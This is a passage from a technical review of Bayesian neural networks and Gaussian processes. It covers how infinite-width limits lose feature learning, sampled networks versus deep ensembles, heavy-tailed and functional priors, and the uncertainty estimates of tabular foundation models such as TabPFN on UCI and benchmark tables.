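The expression in brackets is ordinary GP regression with the kernel $k_h$. The finite model averages these predictions over many kernels, weighting each by the posterior of $h$, which depends on the targets. As the hidden layers widen, the random kernel converges to a fixed kernel. In that limit, its posterior equals its prior, and the average reduces to GP regression with the limiting kernel. Pleiss and Cunningham make this argument for both deep GPs and BNNs, citing a theorem by Hron and colleagues that convergence of the prior implies convergence of the posterior.

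The earlier deep GP with two possible kernels shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each hidden unit gives two outputs a correlation of either 0.95 or 0.05, with equal probability, and a layer with several units uses the average. Before any data, the expected correlation is 0.5 at every width. Observing a noise-free difference of 3 between the outputs lowers it to 0.05 with one unit, 0.16 with two and 0.42 with 16, but leaves it at 0.5 with infinitely many.

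Pleiss and Cunningham's own illustration is a noisy step function with one input. They fit a two-layer deep GP with squared exponential kernels. With one hidden unit, the model fits the jump at $x = 0$, because the first layer can stretch the input there. The posterior kernel has long-range correlations on the flat parts near $x = \pm1$ and short-range correlations near the jump. As width grows, the prior approaches a GP with the kernel

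$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\big(e^{-|x-x'|^2/2} - 1\big),$$

which depends only on the distance between inputs and so treats the jump like any other place. That GP smooths over the step. A shorter length-scale would sharpen the fit at the jump, but it would also make the function rougher on the flat parts.

The finite model's epistemic variance is the variance under each plausible kernel, averaged across kernels, plus the variance among the kernels' predictions. The observed targets affect both terms.

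### Narrow and wide models on six tables

Once its hidden layer is fixed, a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units can only combine 16 functions and a constant. Widening the network therefore increases its capacity but also reduces its adaptability. A single unit of a deep GP already feeds into infinitely many functions, so Pleiss and Cunningham could use deep GPs to change the width without changing the capacity.

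They used the six UCI tables from their depth comparison, again with at most 1,000 training rows, and gave two-layer models of every width the same prior mean and covariance. They sampled the posteriors with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that uses the gradient of the posterior. They limited the number of rows because the exact GP computations inside the sampler require a lot of computation.

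For deep GPs, the test log-likelihood was best at a width of 1 or 2 and fell almost steadily as width grew. For BNNs with one hidden layer, the best width was usually 8 to 16 units, and with two hidden layers it was at most 8 units per layer. RMSE also generally got worse with width. The standard UCI network has 50 units, so by this measure it is wider than ideal for a BNN.

The exact optimal width for deep GPs is uncertain because the sampler, NUTS, had trouble at width 1. In a control experiment, Pleiss and Cunningham generated data from deep GPs of known width. The width-1 model scored clearly worse than the others even on data from a width-1 model, which suggests that NUTS had not produced good posterior samples.

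They also used the marginal likelihood to measure how well the learned kernels fit the training targets, and narrow models again did best. This confirms that the kernels adapt, but any model that can adjust its kernel to the targets should do well on this measure, so the test scores are better evidence that adapting helps.

The infinite-width GP is the weakest part of this experiment, as it was in the depth comparison, because the optimiser that chose its hyperparameters ran for only 100 steps. The width results give scores only relative to this GP, but the supplement gives RMSEs for the depth comparison. Three layers beat one there on five of the six tables. On Yacht, the RMSE was 0.327 with one layer and 0.229 with three, in units of the target's standard deviation. The NNGP in the 2020 comparison reached about 0.027 with a similar number of training rows.

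If the limiting GPs in the width experiment fitted as badly, the results do not establish that a narrow BNN beats a well-tuned GP.

Pleiss and Cunningham also trained ordinary networks, without sampling, on handwritten digits. Training with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. With a strong penalty, accuracy peaked at around 1,000 units per layer. With almost no penalty, extra width reduced accuracy only slightly or improved it, and these lightly penalised networks tended to be the most accurate. Pleiss and Cunningham suggest that their theory may not apply to them, since the implied prior is so broad that a Bayesian reading makes little sense. They also acknowledge that infinite-width models have often beaten finite ones, as in Arora and colleagues' study of small classification tables.

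### Sampled networks and deep ensembles

For larger networks, good posterior samples have been hard to get. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used hundreds of specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes NUTS, on modern networks. The predictive distributions from deep ensembles differed from those of the sampled posterior, but were closer to them than those from standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights. The sampled BNNs detected unfamiliar inputs well but performed surprisingly poorly when the test data had shifted. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), some chains needed more than 60 million passes through the data, and later researchers questioned whether even those had explored the whole posterior.

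Sampling takes much less compute on small tables. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) compared sampled BNNs with ten-member deep ensembles on four regression tables in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 units, or about 700 weights and biases. They started each chain at a trained ensemble member, tuned the sampler for 50,000 steps, and then kept 1,000 samples. The comparison therefore measures what sampling around the trained networks adds to an ensemble.

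The table gives means over three train-test splits, with standard deviations for the log predictive density. This is NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Rows | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, sampled BNN | Log density, ensemble | Log density, sampled BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 0.269 | 0.184 | −0.293 ± 0.096 | 0.016 ± 0.293 |
| Bikesharing | 17,379 | 0.253 | 0.262 | −0.223 ± 0.181 | −0.060 ± 0.096 |
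| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.297 | 0.270 | −0.510 ± 0.189 | 0.042 ± 0.056 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 1.561 ± 0.101 | 1.947 ± 0.047 |

The sampled BNN has the better density on all four tables and the lower RMSE on all but Bikesharing. The density gains on Concrete and Energy look reliable, but with only three splits, those on Airfoil and Bikesharing could be due to chance.

Some of the gain probably comes from the ensemble's badly sized error bars. With constant error bars of the right size, an RMSE of 0.297 on Concrete would give a log density of about −0.21, 0.3 better than the ensemble's score. Rescaling its error bars on a validation set might therefore have closed roughly half the gap.

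Kobialka and colleagues also compared the methods with equal computing time. On Airfoil, sampling one chain took about 12 times as long as training one network, so they compared 10 chains with 125 ensemble members. The sampled BNN had a log density of 0.77 and an RMSE of 0.14, compared with 0.03 and 0.29 for the ensemble. Both log densities are much better than those in the table, so the set-up evidently differed. On Ionosphere, a classification table with 351 rows, one chain had a log score of −0.15 and an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with −0.29 and 91.5% for 8,000 ensemble members. The accuracies correspond to 67 and 65 correct out of 71 test rows, so only the log score suggests a real difference.

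*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* reports the opposite pattern. It compares ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles whose members are approximate BNNs. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones generally did as well or better on test data resembling the training data. Many common BNN methods approximate the posterior only crudely around each trained network, which may explain part of the disagreement.

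None of these studies includes an infinite-width GP, but two of their datasets are also in the standard benchmark. If Kobialka and colleagues scaled the targets to unit variance, as the RMSEs suggest, converting back to the original units gives the following approximate comparison with Adlam and colleagues' NNGP.

| Dataset | RMSE, sampled BNN | RMSE, NNGP | NLL, sampled BNN | NLL, NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
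| Concrete | 4.5 | 5.25 | 2.8 | 3.19 |
| Energy | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 1.01 |

The BNN did better than the NNGP on every score despite training on 70% of the rows rather than 80%, but the two were tested on different splits. The ensemble Thompson and colleagues trained in 2026 matches the BNN on Energy (0.38), so beating the NNGP there does not require sampling. On Concrete, the BNN's NLL is also better than that ensemble's 3.03 and the older ReLU GP's 2.96.

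Kobialka and colleagues also found that the posterior of an individual weight in a large network is almost the same as its prior. In a network with $M$ hidden units that computes a line of slope $\beta$, each weight's posterior has a mean of zero and nearly its prior variance. The data show up only in the covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which is about $\beta/M$. For a slope of 1 and 100 units, each covariance is about 0.01, and the 100 covariances add up to the full slope. A histogram of single weights is therefore a poor test of whether a wide BNN has learned anything.

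### A random scale on the last layer

As noted earlier, a random variance shared by all the output weights turns the infinite-width limit into a mixture of GPs. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, work out this case, with a prior $\mathcal{H}$ for the variance:

$$\sigma_v^2 \sim \mathcal{H}, \qquad f \mid \sigma_v^2 \sim \mathcal{GP}(0,\ \sigma_v^2\,\bar K),$$

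where $\bar K$ is the NNGP kernel for a last-layer variance of 1. The GPs in the mixture differ only in scale. If $\mathcal{H}$ is an inverse gamma distribution with shape $a$, the mixture is a Student-t process, in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint t distribution with $\nu = 2a$ degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, and the posterior still has a closed form.

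That closed form shows how little the extra randomness can learn. Let $A$ be the scale matrix of the training targets, with the noise included, so that the random variance multiplies kernel and noise together. The posterior mean is the same as for a GP, and the squared width of every error bar is multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + \mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{\nu + n}.$$

Surprisingly large targets thus widen all the error bars by the same factor. In the earlier one-point example, an observation of 5 leaves the GP's standard deviation at 0.82, but a t process with $\nu = 4$ raises the corresponding width to 1.9. The similarity between any two rows stays fixed, however, so the model still learns no features.

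The heavy tails also disappear as data accumulate, because the posterior has $\nu + n$ degrees of freedom. With the 277 training rows of Yacht, the posterior is practically Gaussian, and the factor is close to the one obtained by fitting the kernel's scale by marginal likelihood.

On the eight UCI regression tables, the t process had a lower NLL than the NNGP on five and a higher one on three. Its largest gains were on Yacht (0.17 against 1.07) and Energy (0.67 against 1.01), and its largest loss was on Naval (−8.04 against −10.01). Lee and colleagues ran only their own model and took the other scores from Adlam and colleagues. Naval has thousands of training rows, so a t process and a GP with a well-fitted scale should be almost identical there, and the gap of two points must come from other settings. Other settings could also explain the gains. An automatically fitted scale may have helped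 too, since the 2020 search had no separate scale for the kernel.

Training an ensemble does not produce this posterior. Lee and colleagues prove that if networks start with random last-layer scales and train on squared error, the distribution of the trained networks still mixes over the prior for the scale, without updating it on the data. The ensemble's predictions have heavier tails, but their spread does not widen when the targets are unexpectedly large.

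### Weights with infinite variance

A scale shared within an inner layer can do more, because it changes the shape of the kernel as well as its size. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) proves more generally that when the weights depend on one another, the infinite-width posterior can be a mixture of Gaussians, in which the data update a distribution over kernel matrices.

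Loría and Bhadra (2024) build a practical model of this type in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*. Each layer's weights share a random scale whose distribution has a tail heavy enough to give the weights infinite variance. The outputs then follow an $\alpha$-stable distribution, which is Gaussian at $\alpha = 2$ and has infinite variance when $\alpha < 2$. Given the scales, the network is a GP whose kernel follows a recursion like Cho and Saul's. They sample the scales and average the GP predictions, as in the mixture formula above.

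The first layer has a separate scale for each input column, so its kernel is

$$\Sigma^1(x,x') = \sum_{m} s_m\,x_m x'_m.$$

A column that does not help predict the targets can therefore get a small $s_m$ and have little effect on the predictions. With one hidden layer, the model for Boston has 13 column scales and one layer scale. Its "feature learning" only adjusts these 14 numbers, so it has far less freedom than a finite hidden layer.

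Loría and Bhadra (2023) describe an earlier method in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*. It also used a conditional GP, but the computation it required grew as $n^{d+2}$ for $d$ columns, which would be $n^{15}$ for Boston. The 2024 version avoids this by working with kernels throughout.

Its clearest advantage is on functions with jumps. On a single step of height 5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, its RMSE was 0.57, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for two ordinary GPs. Varying the depth between 3 and 16 layers made almost no difference. Loría and Bhadra then compared RMSEs on three UCI tables, training on 19 of 20 folds and testing on the remaining one. The inverse Wishart process in the table is a different remedy that adds artificial noise to the kernels.

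| Method | Boston | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-variance weights | 2.59 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Deep inverse Wishart process | 2.85 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GP, Bayesian fit | 2.58 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| GP, maximum likelihood | 3.93 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| NNGP | 3.00 | 2.18 | 3.88 |

The infinite-variance model has the lowest error on Energy and Yacht and nearly ties for the lowest on Boston. Its large lead over the NNGP on Energy and Yacht mostly reflects how that NNGP was fitted, since Adlam and colleagues' NNGP had RMSEs of 0.57 and 0.41 on the same datasets with fewer training rows. Compared with their NNGP, the infinite-variance model's error is about a fifth lower on Energy and a quarter lower on Yacht, and some of that difference may come from its extra training rows.

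The column scales could explain much of the remaining difference. They don't require heavy tails or a random kernel, because Williams's 1997 kernel already allows a separate weight variance for each column. Running an NNGP with fitted column variances on the same folds would separate the effect of the column scales from that of the heavy tails and random kernel. The comparison should also include NLL, because one purpose of these priors is better error bars.

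## Do priors chosen or learned over functions do better?

A BNN usually predicts better with a chosen prior over functions than with a default Gaussian prior on its weights. It is unclear whether such a BNN beats a well-trained deep ensemble, or even the GP that supplied the prior. Tabular foundation models instead learn to predict by training on synthetic tables, and they rank classes better than older methods on small classification tables. Their error bars are not clearly better than a GP's. In a regression comparison from June 2026, the foundation model TabPFN v2.5 and a default GP each had the better interval score about half the time.

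### Functions nobody chose

A typical BNN has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1 on every weight and bias. It is convenient, but few people would pick it for the functions it generates. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) plots random functions from such networks with tanh units. As the number of layers rose from two to eight, the functions flattened into horizontal lines. The earlier theory of order and chaos explains why. Tran and colleagues divide each layer's sums by the square root of its width, so the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ is 1. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so $\chi$ cannot exceed 1 either, and the network is never chaotic.

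Classifiers have a similar problem. Random convolutional networks for handwritten digits each put most of their probability on a single class across the whole dataset. That class differed between networks, so averaging over many of them hid the problem.

The NNGP's kernel also comes from the network's architecture rather than from knowledge of the data. With a standard GP kernel, a modeller can set a length-scale for each column and an overall amplitude, which both have a direct meaning, but it is difficult to give a finite network such a prior.

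### Training a network against a GP prior

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply variational inference to functions instead of weights. They adjust a distribution $q$ to fit the data without straying far from the prior, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big],$$

where $p(f)$ is a GP prior and $q(f)$ is the distribution over functions from a network with random weights. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of two densities. Functions have no density, but Sun and colleagues prove that the divergence between two random functions is the largest divergence one can find by comparing their values at a finite set of inputs.

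That largest value can be infinite. For example, the network $f(x) = wx$ has one random weight, and its value at $x=2$ is always exactly twice its value at $x=1$, so the pair of values lies on a line. A squared exponential GP gives that line zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. For a larger network with $P$ weights, the divergence is also infinite at any set of more than $P$ inputs.

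Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the two distributions at only a few inputs in each training step. For the small UCI tables, they use 20 training inputs and 5 random points, far fewer than the 751 weights and biases of a 50-unit network for the Boston dataset. They also tried choosing the inputs adversarially to maximise the divergence. This generalised poorly, probably because those inputs lie near the training data, which leaves the network unconstrained by the prior elsewhere.

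The divergence at 25 inputs underestimates the full divergence, so the method increases its weight. On Boston, with about 455 training rows, the prior gets roughly 23 times the weight it has in the original formula. The balance between prior and data is partly set by hand, so the result is only loosely a Bayesian posterior.

The next table gives NLLs for this method and for Bayes by Backprop, a variational method with a prior on the weights. Both used one hidden layer of 50 units and ten random splits. The last column repeats the ensemble scores from Thompson and colleagues (2026), which come from different splits.

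| Dataset | Prior on weights | GP prior on functions | Ensemble, Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.60 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| Concrete | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| Energy | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Yacht | 2.41 | 1.03 | −0.04 |

The GP prior improved results on four of the five datasets, by a large margin on Energy and Yacht. It did better than the ensemble on Boston and Wine and worse on the other three.

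The table omits the most obvious competitor, the GP itself. Sun and colleagues restricted this test to datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows so they could fit the GP's hyperparameters exactly. At that size, exact GP predictions take seconds, and the network only approximates them. In a one-dimensional example, the network's predictions were very similar to the GP's, with slightly smaller uncertainty.

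Sun and colleagues did include the GP in a test on contextual bandits, where a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the reward. Regret measures the reward lost by choosing badly, and random choice scores 100. The best functional BNN had a mean regret of 40.9, the GP that served as its prior 41.7, and dropout also 41.7. These figures do not support their description of the lead as wide. The test does show that the functional BNN is less sensitive to network width than a BNN with a prior on its weights. When they widened the hidden layer from 50 to 500 units, regret rose from 52.7 to 66.2 for the BNN with a prior on its weights but barely changed for the functional BNN (from 41.9 to 41.3).

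Later papers try to avoid the infinite divergence. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) shows that the divergence between functions is never larger than the divergence between weights if the prior and the posterior use the same architecture. It can still be infinite if the architectures differ. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this bound, so its prior must also come from a network and cannot be a GP. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) replaces the divergence with a regularised version that is well defined.

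In *FSP-Laplace*, Cinquin and Pförtner (2024) put a GP prior on the functions during training. Instead of using variational inference, they then linearise the trained network and fit a Gaussian to the posterior around its peak. The prior lets a modeller specify, for example, that a function is periodic. Cinquin and Pförtner describe the method as competitive on ordinary prediction problems, where such knowledge is unavailable.

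### Matching the weights to a GP

Tran and colleagues keep the prior on the weights but tune it until the random functions look like draws from a chosen GP. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Turning a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 into one with standard deviation 2 means moving each point $x$ to $2x$, an average distance of 0.80. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance stays finite when one distribution lies entirely on a line or surface. It also has a second form that needs only samples:

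$$W_1(p, q) = \sup_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[\phi(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\phi(f)],$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all functions whose slope is at most 1.

Each round of tuning draws 128 functions from the GP and 128 from the network, and evaluates them at 100 inputs. A small auxiliary network serves as $\phi$ and is trained for 200 steps to separate the two groups. The weight prior is then updated once to bring them closer together. The simplest version tunes only one weight variance and one bias variance per layer. A hierarchical version makes these variances random as well.

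The target prior is a mixture of GPs with random length-scales and amplitudes, and the tuning does not use the observed outcomes. Tran and colleagues then sample the posterior with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works on small batches of rows. They choose the noise variance using validation rows.

They compared the result with default Gaussian weights and five-member deep ensembles, using ten splits. The NLLs below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 tanh units on six UCI datasets, with the 2026 ensemble's again shown alongside.

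| Dataset | Default weights | GP-matched weights | Ensemble, Tran and colleagues | Ensemble, Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.54 | 2.48 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Concrete | 3.11 | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| Energy | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.38 |
| Naval | −6.41 | −6.43 | −5.25 | −6.96 |
| Power | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.58 |

The comparison between the two weight priors is the most informative because both use the same network, sampler and noise level. Matching the GP improved NLL on all six tables, as well as on Kin8nm and Protein, mostly by 0.02 to 0.14.

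The matched BNN also beat Tran and colleagues' ensemble on all six datasets, but the prior explains little of the large gaps. On Energy, a BNN with the default prior on its weights already closed 1.59 points of the 1.72-point gap. The ensemble was also badly trained. It made 50 passes through the data, and its RMSE on Energy was 1.38, compared with 0.39 for the 2026 ensemble. The BNN's four chains made about 45 times as many weight updates on Energy as the five ensemble members combined.

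The matched BNN is ahead of the 2026 ensemble on Boston and Wine, roughly level with it on Concrete and Energy, and behind it on Naval, Power and Kin8nm (−1.23 against −1.34). These results are much weaker than the systematic lead over deep ensembles that Tran and colleagues report.

Their experiment also varied the number of layers alone, which the other ensemble studies did not. From one hidden layer to eight, the ensemble's NLL improved on five of the six tables, for example from 2.08 to 1.71 on Energy. This may be because deeper networks learn faster in 50 passes, so a fully trained ensemble might not improve with depth. The BNN with default weights got worse on all eight tables, as expected from a prior that flattens with depth. The BNN with matched variances also got worse on all eight, and with eight layers it did worse than default weights on Energy, Kin8nm and Protein. Evidently,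 one pair of variances per layer is not enough to make a deep network behave like the target GP. The hierarchical version held up better and beat default weights on all eight tables at that depth.

On all seven UCI classification datasets that Tran and colleagues used, the hierarchical matched prior had a better NLL than the ensemble. The difference was negligible on HTRU2 (0.066 against 0.067) and largest on Letter (0.115 against 0.147). A default hierarchical prior, with no GP involved, also beat the ensemble on five of the seven. The smallest of these datasets has 10,980 training rows, so the results provide little evidence about small tables, where a prior should matter most.

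Tran and colleagues did not compare their method with the target GP either, which leaves a gap in the argument for it. Since only the prior over functions matters for predictions, a BNN that matched its target perfectly would make the same predictions as the GP but need much more computation on a small table. If a matched BNN beats its GP, the reason must be the imperfect match, perhaps because the finite network can still adapt its features. The case for matching is stronger on large tables, where the exact GP is too slow.

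Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, match a GP prior more closely with a simpler network. The kernel of a wide one-layer network depends on its activation function, so they train the activation function along with the variances. Because such a network is nearly Gaussian, they can use a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a closed form for Gaussians and needs no auxiliary network. Learning both the activation and the variances gave the best fit to a GP with a Matérn kernel, a common choice for rougher functions, while learning the activation alone was not enough. On a one-dimensional regression problem, one wide layer matched or beat Tran and colleagues' deeper networks in both the prior and the posterior. They did not test the method on the UCI tables.

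A better prior may not improve the NLL of individual predictions. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) add a frozen prior network to a trainable one, much as He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each ensemble member. They pretrain the frozen network to imitate functions drawn from a transformed GP. In simulations, all the priors they tried had similar NLLs on individual test points, but only the well-specified priors did well when several points were scored jointly.

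The difference matters whenever a decision involves several rows. Suppose that under two models, each of two houses has a 50% chance of being overpriced. The chance that both are overpriced is 25% under the first model, whose errors are independent, and 43% under the second, whose errors are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. The usual NLL, which scores one row at a time, is the same for both models.

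### Learning to predict from synthetic tables

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) never computes a posterior explicitly. Its developers write a program that generates random tables, and this program is the prior. They then train a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on a great many of these tables. It receives the labelled rows $D$ of one table together with a new input $x_*$, and predicts a distribution $q$ for the hidden target $y_*$. Training minimises the NLL, whose average over the synthetic tables is

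$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y_*\mid x_*, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid x_*,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_*,D)\big]\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

Here $p(\cdot\mid x_*,D)$ is the exact Bayesian prediction under the prior. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so a transformer that minimises the loss perfectly makes the exact Bayesian prediction.

For example, suppose the program generates two equally likely kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Each synthetic dataset contains one toss, and the task is to predict the next. Among datasets that begin with heads, the next toss is heads in $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 68\%$. A network trained on enough of these datasets will predict 68%, which is what Bayes' rule gives.

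TabPFN, the best-known PFN for tables, draws its synthetic tables from a mixture of random neural networks and random causal models. Later versions add missing values, outliers and useless columns to these tables. TabPFN's prior includes random networks, as the NNGP's does, but the mixture has no single fixed kernel, so the similarity between two rows can depend on the observed targets. For a numerical target, TabPFN outputs a histogram, which need not be bell-shaped.

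TabPFN's predictions can still go wrong if the transformer approximates the Bayesian prediction badly or if the user's table is unlike anything the program generates. TabPFN also gives only the total uncertainty, without separating the part due to noise from the part due to lack of data.

### TabPFN against a default GP

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with GPs on six artificial functions with 4 to 40 inputs. They used 10 or 40 training rows per input, two noise levels and 20 repetitions. The GPs had a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale for each input, and the researchers kept all of their software's default settings.

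They scored 95% intervals with the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the target falls outside it. Lower scores are better. An interval from 15 to 30 scores 15 if it contains the target, and $15 + 40\times 2 = 95$ if the target is 32. If errors are Gaussian with the same spread everywhere, the best possible average score is about 4.7 times the RMSE, so comparing the two can distinguish bad error bars from bad predictions.

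The table shows median scores in units of the target's standard deviation. The scores for the artificial functions are from the lower noise level. Elevators and Pumadyn are public benchmark datasets.

| Problem | Inputs | Rows | RMSE, GP | RMSE, TabPFN | Interval score, GP | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.111 | 2.460 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
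| Rosenbrock | 10 | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 | 2.206 | 2.084 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.588 | 0.500 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.016 | 0.097 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| Elevators | 18 | 720 | 0.324 | 0.288 | 1.685 | 1.327 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 1,280 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.950 | 1.137 |

The GP won on Griewank by a wide margin. That function is close to a quadratic bowl, which a smooth kernel fits easily. A full quadratic has 66 coefficients with 10 inputs, 231 with 20 and 861 with 40. At ten rows per input, only the 10-input version has more rows than coefficients. The GP's interval score was 0.11 on that version, 1.01 with 20 inputs and 1.55 with 40. At 40 rows per input, all three versions have more rows than coefficients, and every score was below 0.05.

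On Rosenbrock, which has a narrow curved valley, the GP improved little with extra rows, while TabPFN's error fell by almost three quarters. Johnson and colleagues found that a more flexible kernel improved the GP considerably, so its weak result reflects the default kernel.

On both functions, TabPFN's interval scores are close to 4.7 times its RMSE, so its error bars matched the size of its errors even where its predictions were poor. The same is true of the GP on Rosenbrock, so the two models' scores differ there mainly because their predictions differ.

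The error bars really failed on the buckling data. With 40 rows, the GP had smaller errors than TabPFN, but its intervals were only 0.044 wide on average. That width would suit a typical error of 0.011, and the GP's was 0.174. TabPFN's intervals were 0.655 wide and rarely missed. At the higher noise level, the noise alone requires intervals 0.196 wide, and the GP's were 0.203, so they included almost no epistemic uncertainty. A likely cause is that the software picked the single best hyperparameter setting, although many settings are compatible with so few rows. Averaging over the settings, as Williams proposed, should widen the intervals. With 160 rows, the GP did much better than TabPFN on both scores.

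Across the artificial problems, the GP had the better interval score in 17 of the 28 settings with ten rows per input, while TabPFN had the better score in about two thirds of the settings with 40 rows per input. Results on the two real tables were evenly split. TabPFN was much faster on the largest problems. With 1,600 rows and 40 inputs, the GP took about 14 minutes on a CPU to fit Griewank, while TabPFN took 5 seconds on a graphics card, or 2 minutes on the same CPU.

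Newer models have improved the error bars slightly. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell and Knoll (2026) compared a version of TabPFN v2.5 with TabICLv2, from early 2026, on regression tables cut to 3,000 rows. TabICLv2 had the better interval score in 70 of 105 paired tests, with a median improvement of 2%. Fine-tuning TabPFN on each table with a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution improved its interval score in 75 of 100 tests, also by a median of about 2%. They point out that the main leaderboards rank regression models by RMSE and similar scores, which gives developers little reason to work on error bars.

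### Coverage on 112 classification tables

In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative conclusion for classification. They compared four foundation models with boosted trees, simpler classifiers and two kinds of neural network on 112 tables of up to 10,000 rows from the TALENT benchmark collection.

De Melo Costa and colleagues measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which turns class probabilities into sets of classes. The method sets aside some rows for calibration and finds the threshold that the true class's probability exceeds in 90% of them. For a new row, the set contains every class whose probability is above the threshold. The sets contain the true class about 90% of the time overall, however bad the probabilities are. The researchers therefore grouped the test rows by set size, computed the coverage in each group,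 and reported the lowest.

| Model | AUC | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.890 | 0.494 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.889 | 0.496 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.864 | 0.544 |
| Single neural network | 0.833 | 0.508 |
| TabM | 0.832 | 0.569 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.637 |

The foundation models have the highest AUC (area under the ROC curve) but the lowest coverage, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. The coverage gap between the foundation models and boosted trees was wider on 20 very noisy synthetic tables, where coverage was 0.61 for the foundation models and 0.84 for boosted trees.

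However, this score may penalise accuracy. If a classifier is right on 97% of the rows, the threshold can bring coverage down to 90% only by excluding the true class on another 7%, where it is the classifier's top choice. Every other class on those rows is then below the threshold too, so the prediction set is empty. Empty sets never contain the true class, so their group has a coverage of zero. De Melo Costa and colleagues do not mention removing such sets, and their formula takes the minimum coverage over all set sizes. Nearest neighbours has the best score in the table but the worst AUC. NLL or Brier scores would settle whether the foundation models' probabilities are really worse, but the study does not report them.

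TabM is the closest method to a deep ensemble in any of these comparisons. It trains many networks that share most of their weights and averages their predictions. It had the same AUC as the single network and better coverage. No study here compares a foundation model with an ordinary deep ensemble or an NNGP.

### Ensembles of foundation models

Averaging several foundation models adds little, because they make the same mistakes. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) combined six of them on 153 classification tasks and measured how much their errors overlap with the Q-statistic, which is 0 if two classifiers err independently and 1 if one never succeeds where the other fails. The average Q was 0.961. Two classifiers would have a Q of about that if, out of 100 rows, both were right on 83, both were wrong on 9, and each alone was right on 4. If their errors were independent, both would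 be wrong on fewer than 2.

The best combination improved accuracy by 0.18% over the best single model and needed 253 times the compute. Plain weighted averages preserved the models' calibration. Stacking, which trains another classifier on the models' outputs, was competitive on accuracy, but the version that used logistic regression had the worst NLL of the ensembles. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* explains that the extra classifier makes the probabilities too extreme by sharpening the class boundaries.

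*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) pretrains several copies of the same PFN independently, as in a deep ensemble. The ensembles beat their average member on accuracy, AUC and log predictive density at every model size and table size. Only the gain in log density was guaranteed, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. For example, if two members give the true class probabilities of 90% and 50%, their mean of 70% has an NLL of 0.36, while their own NLLs average 0.40. With 1,000 rows, an ensemble did about as well as a single network of the next larger size.

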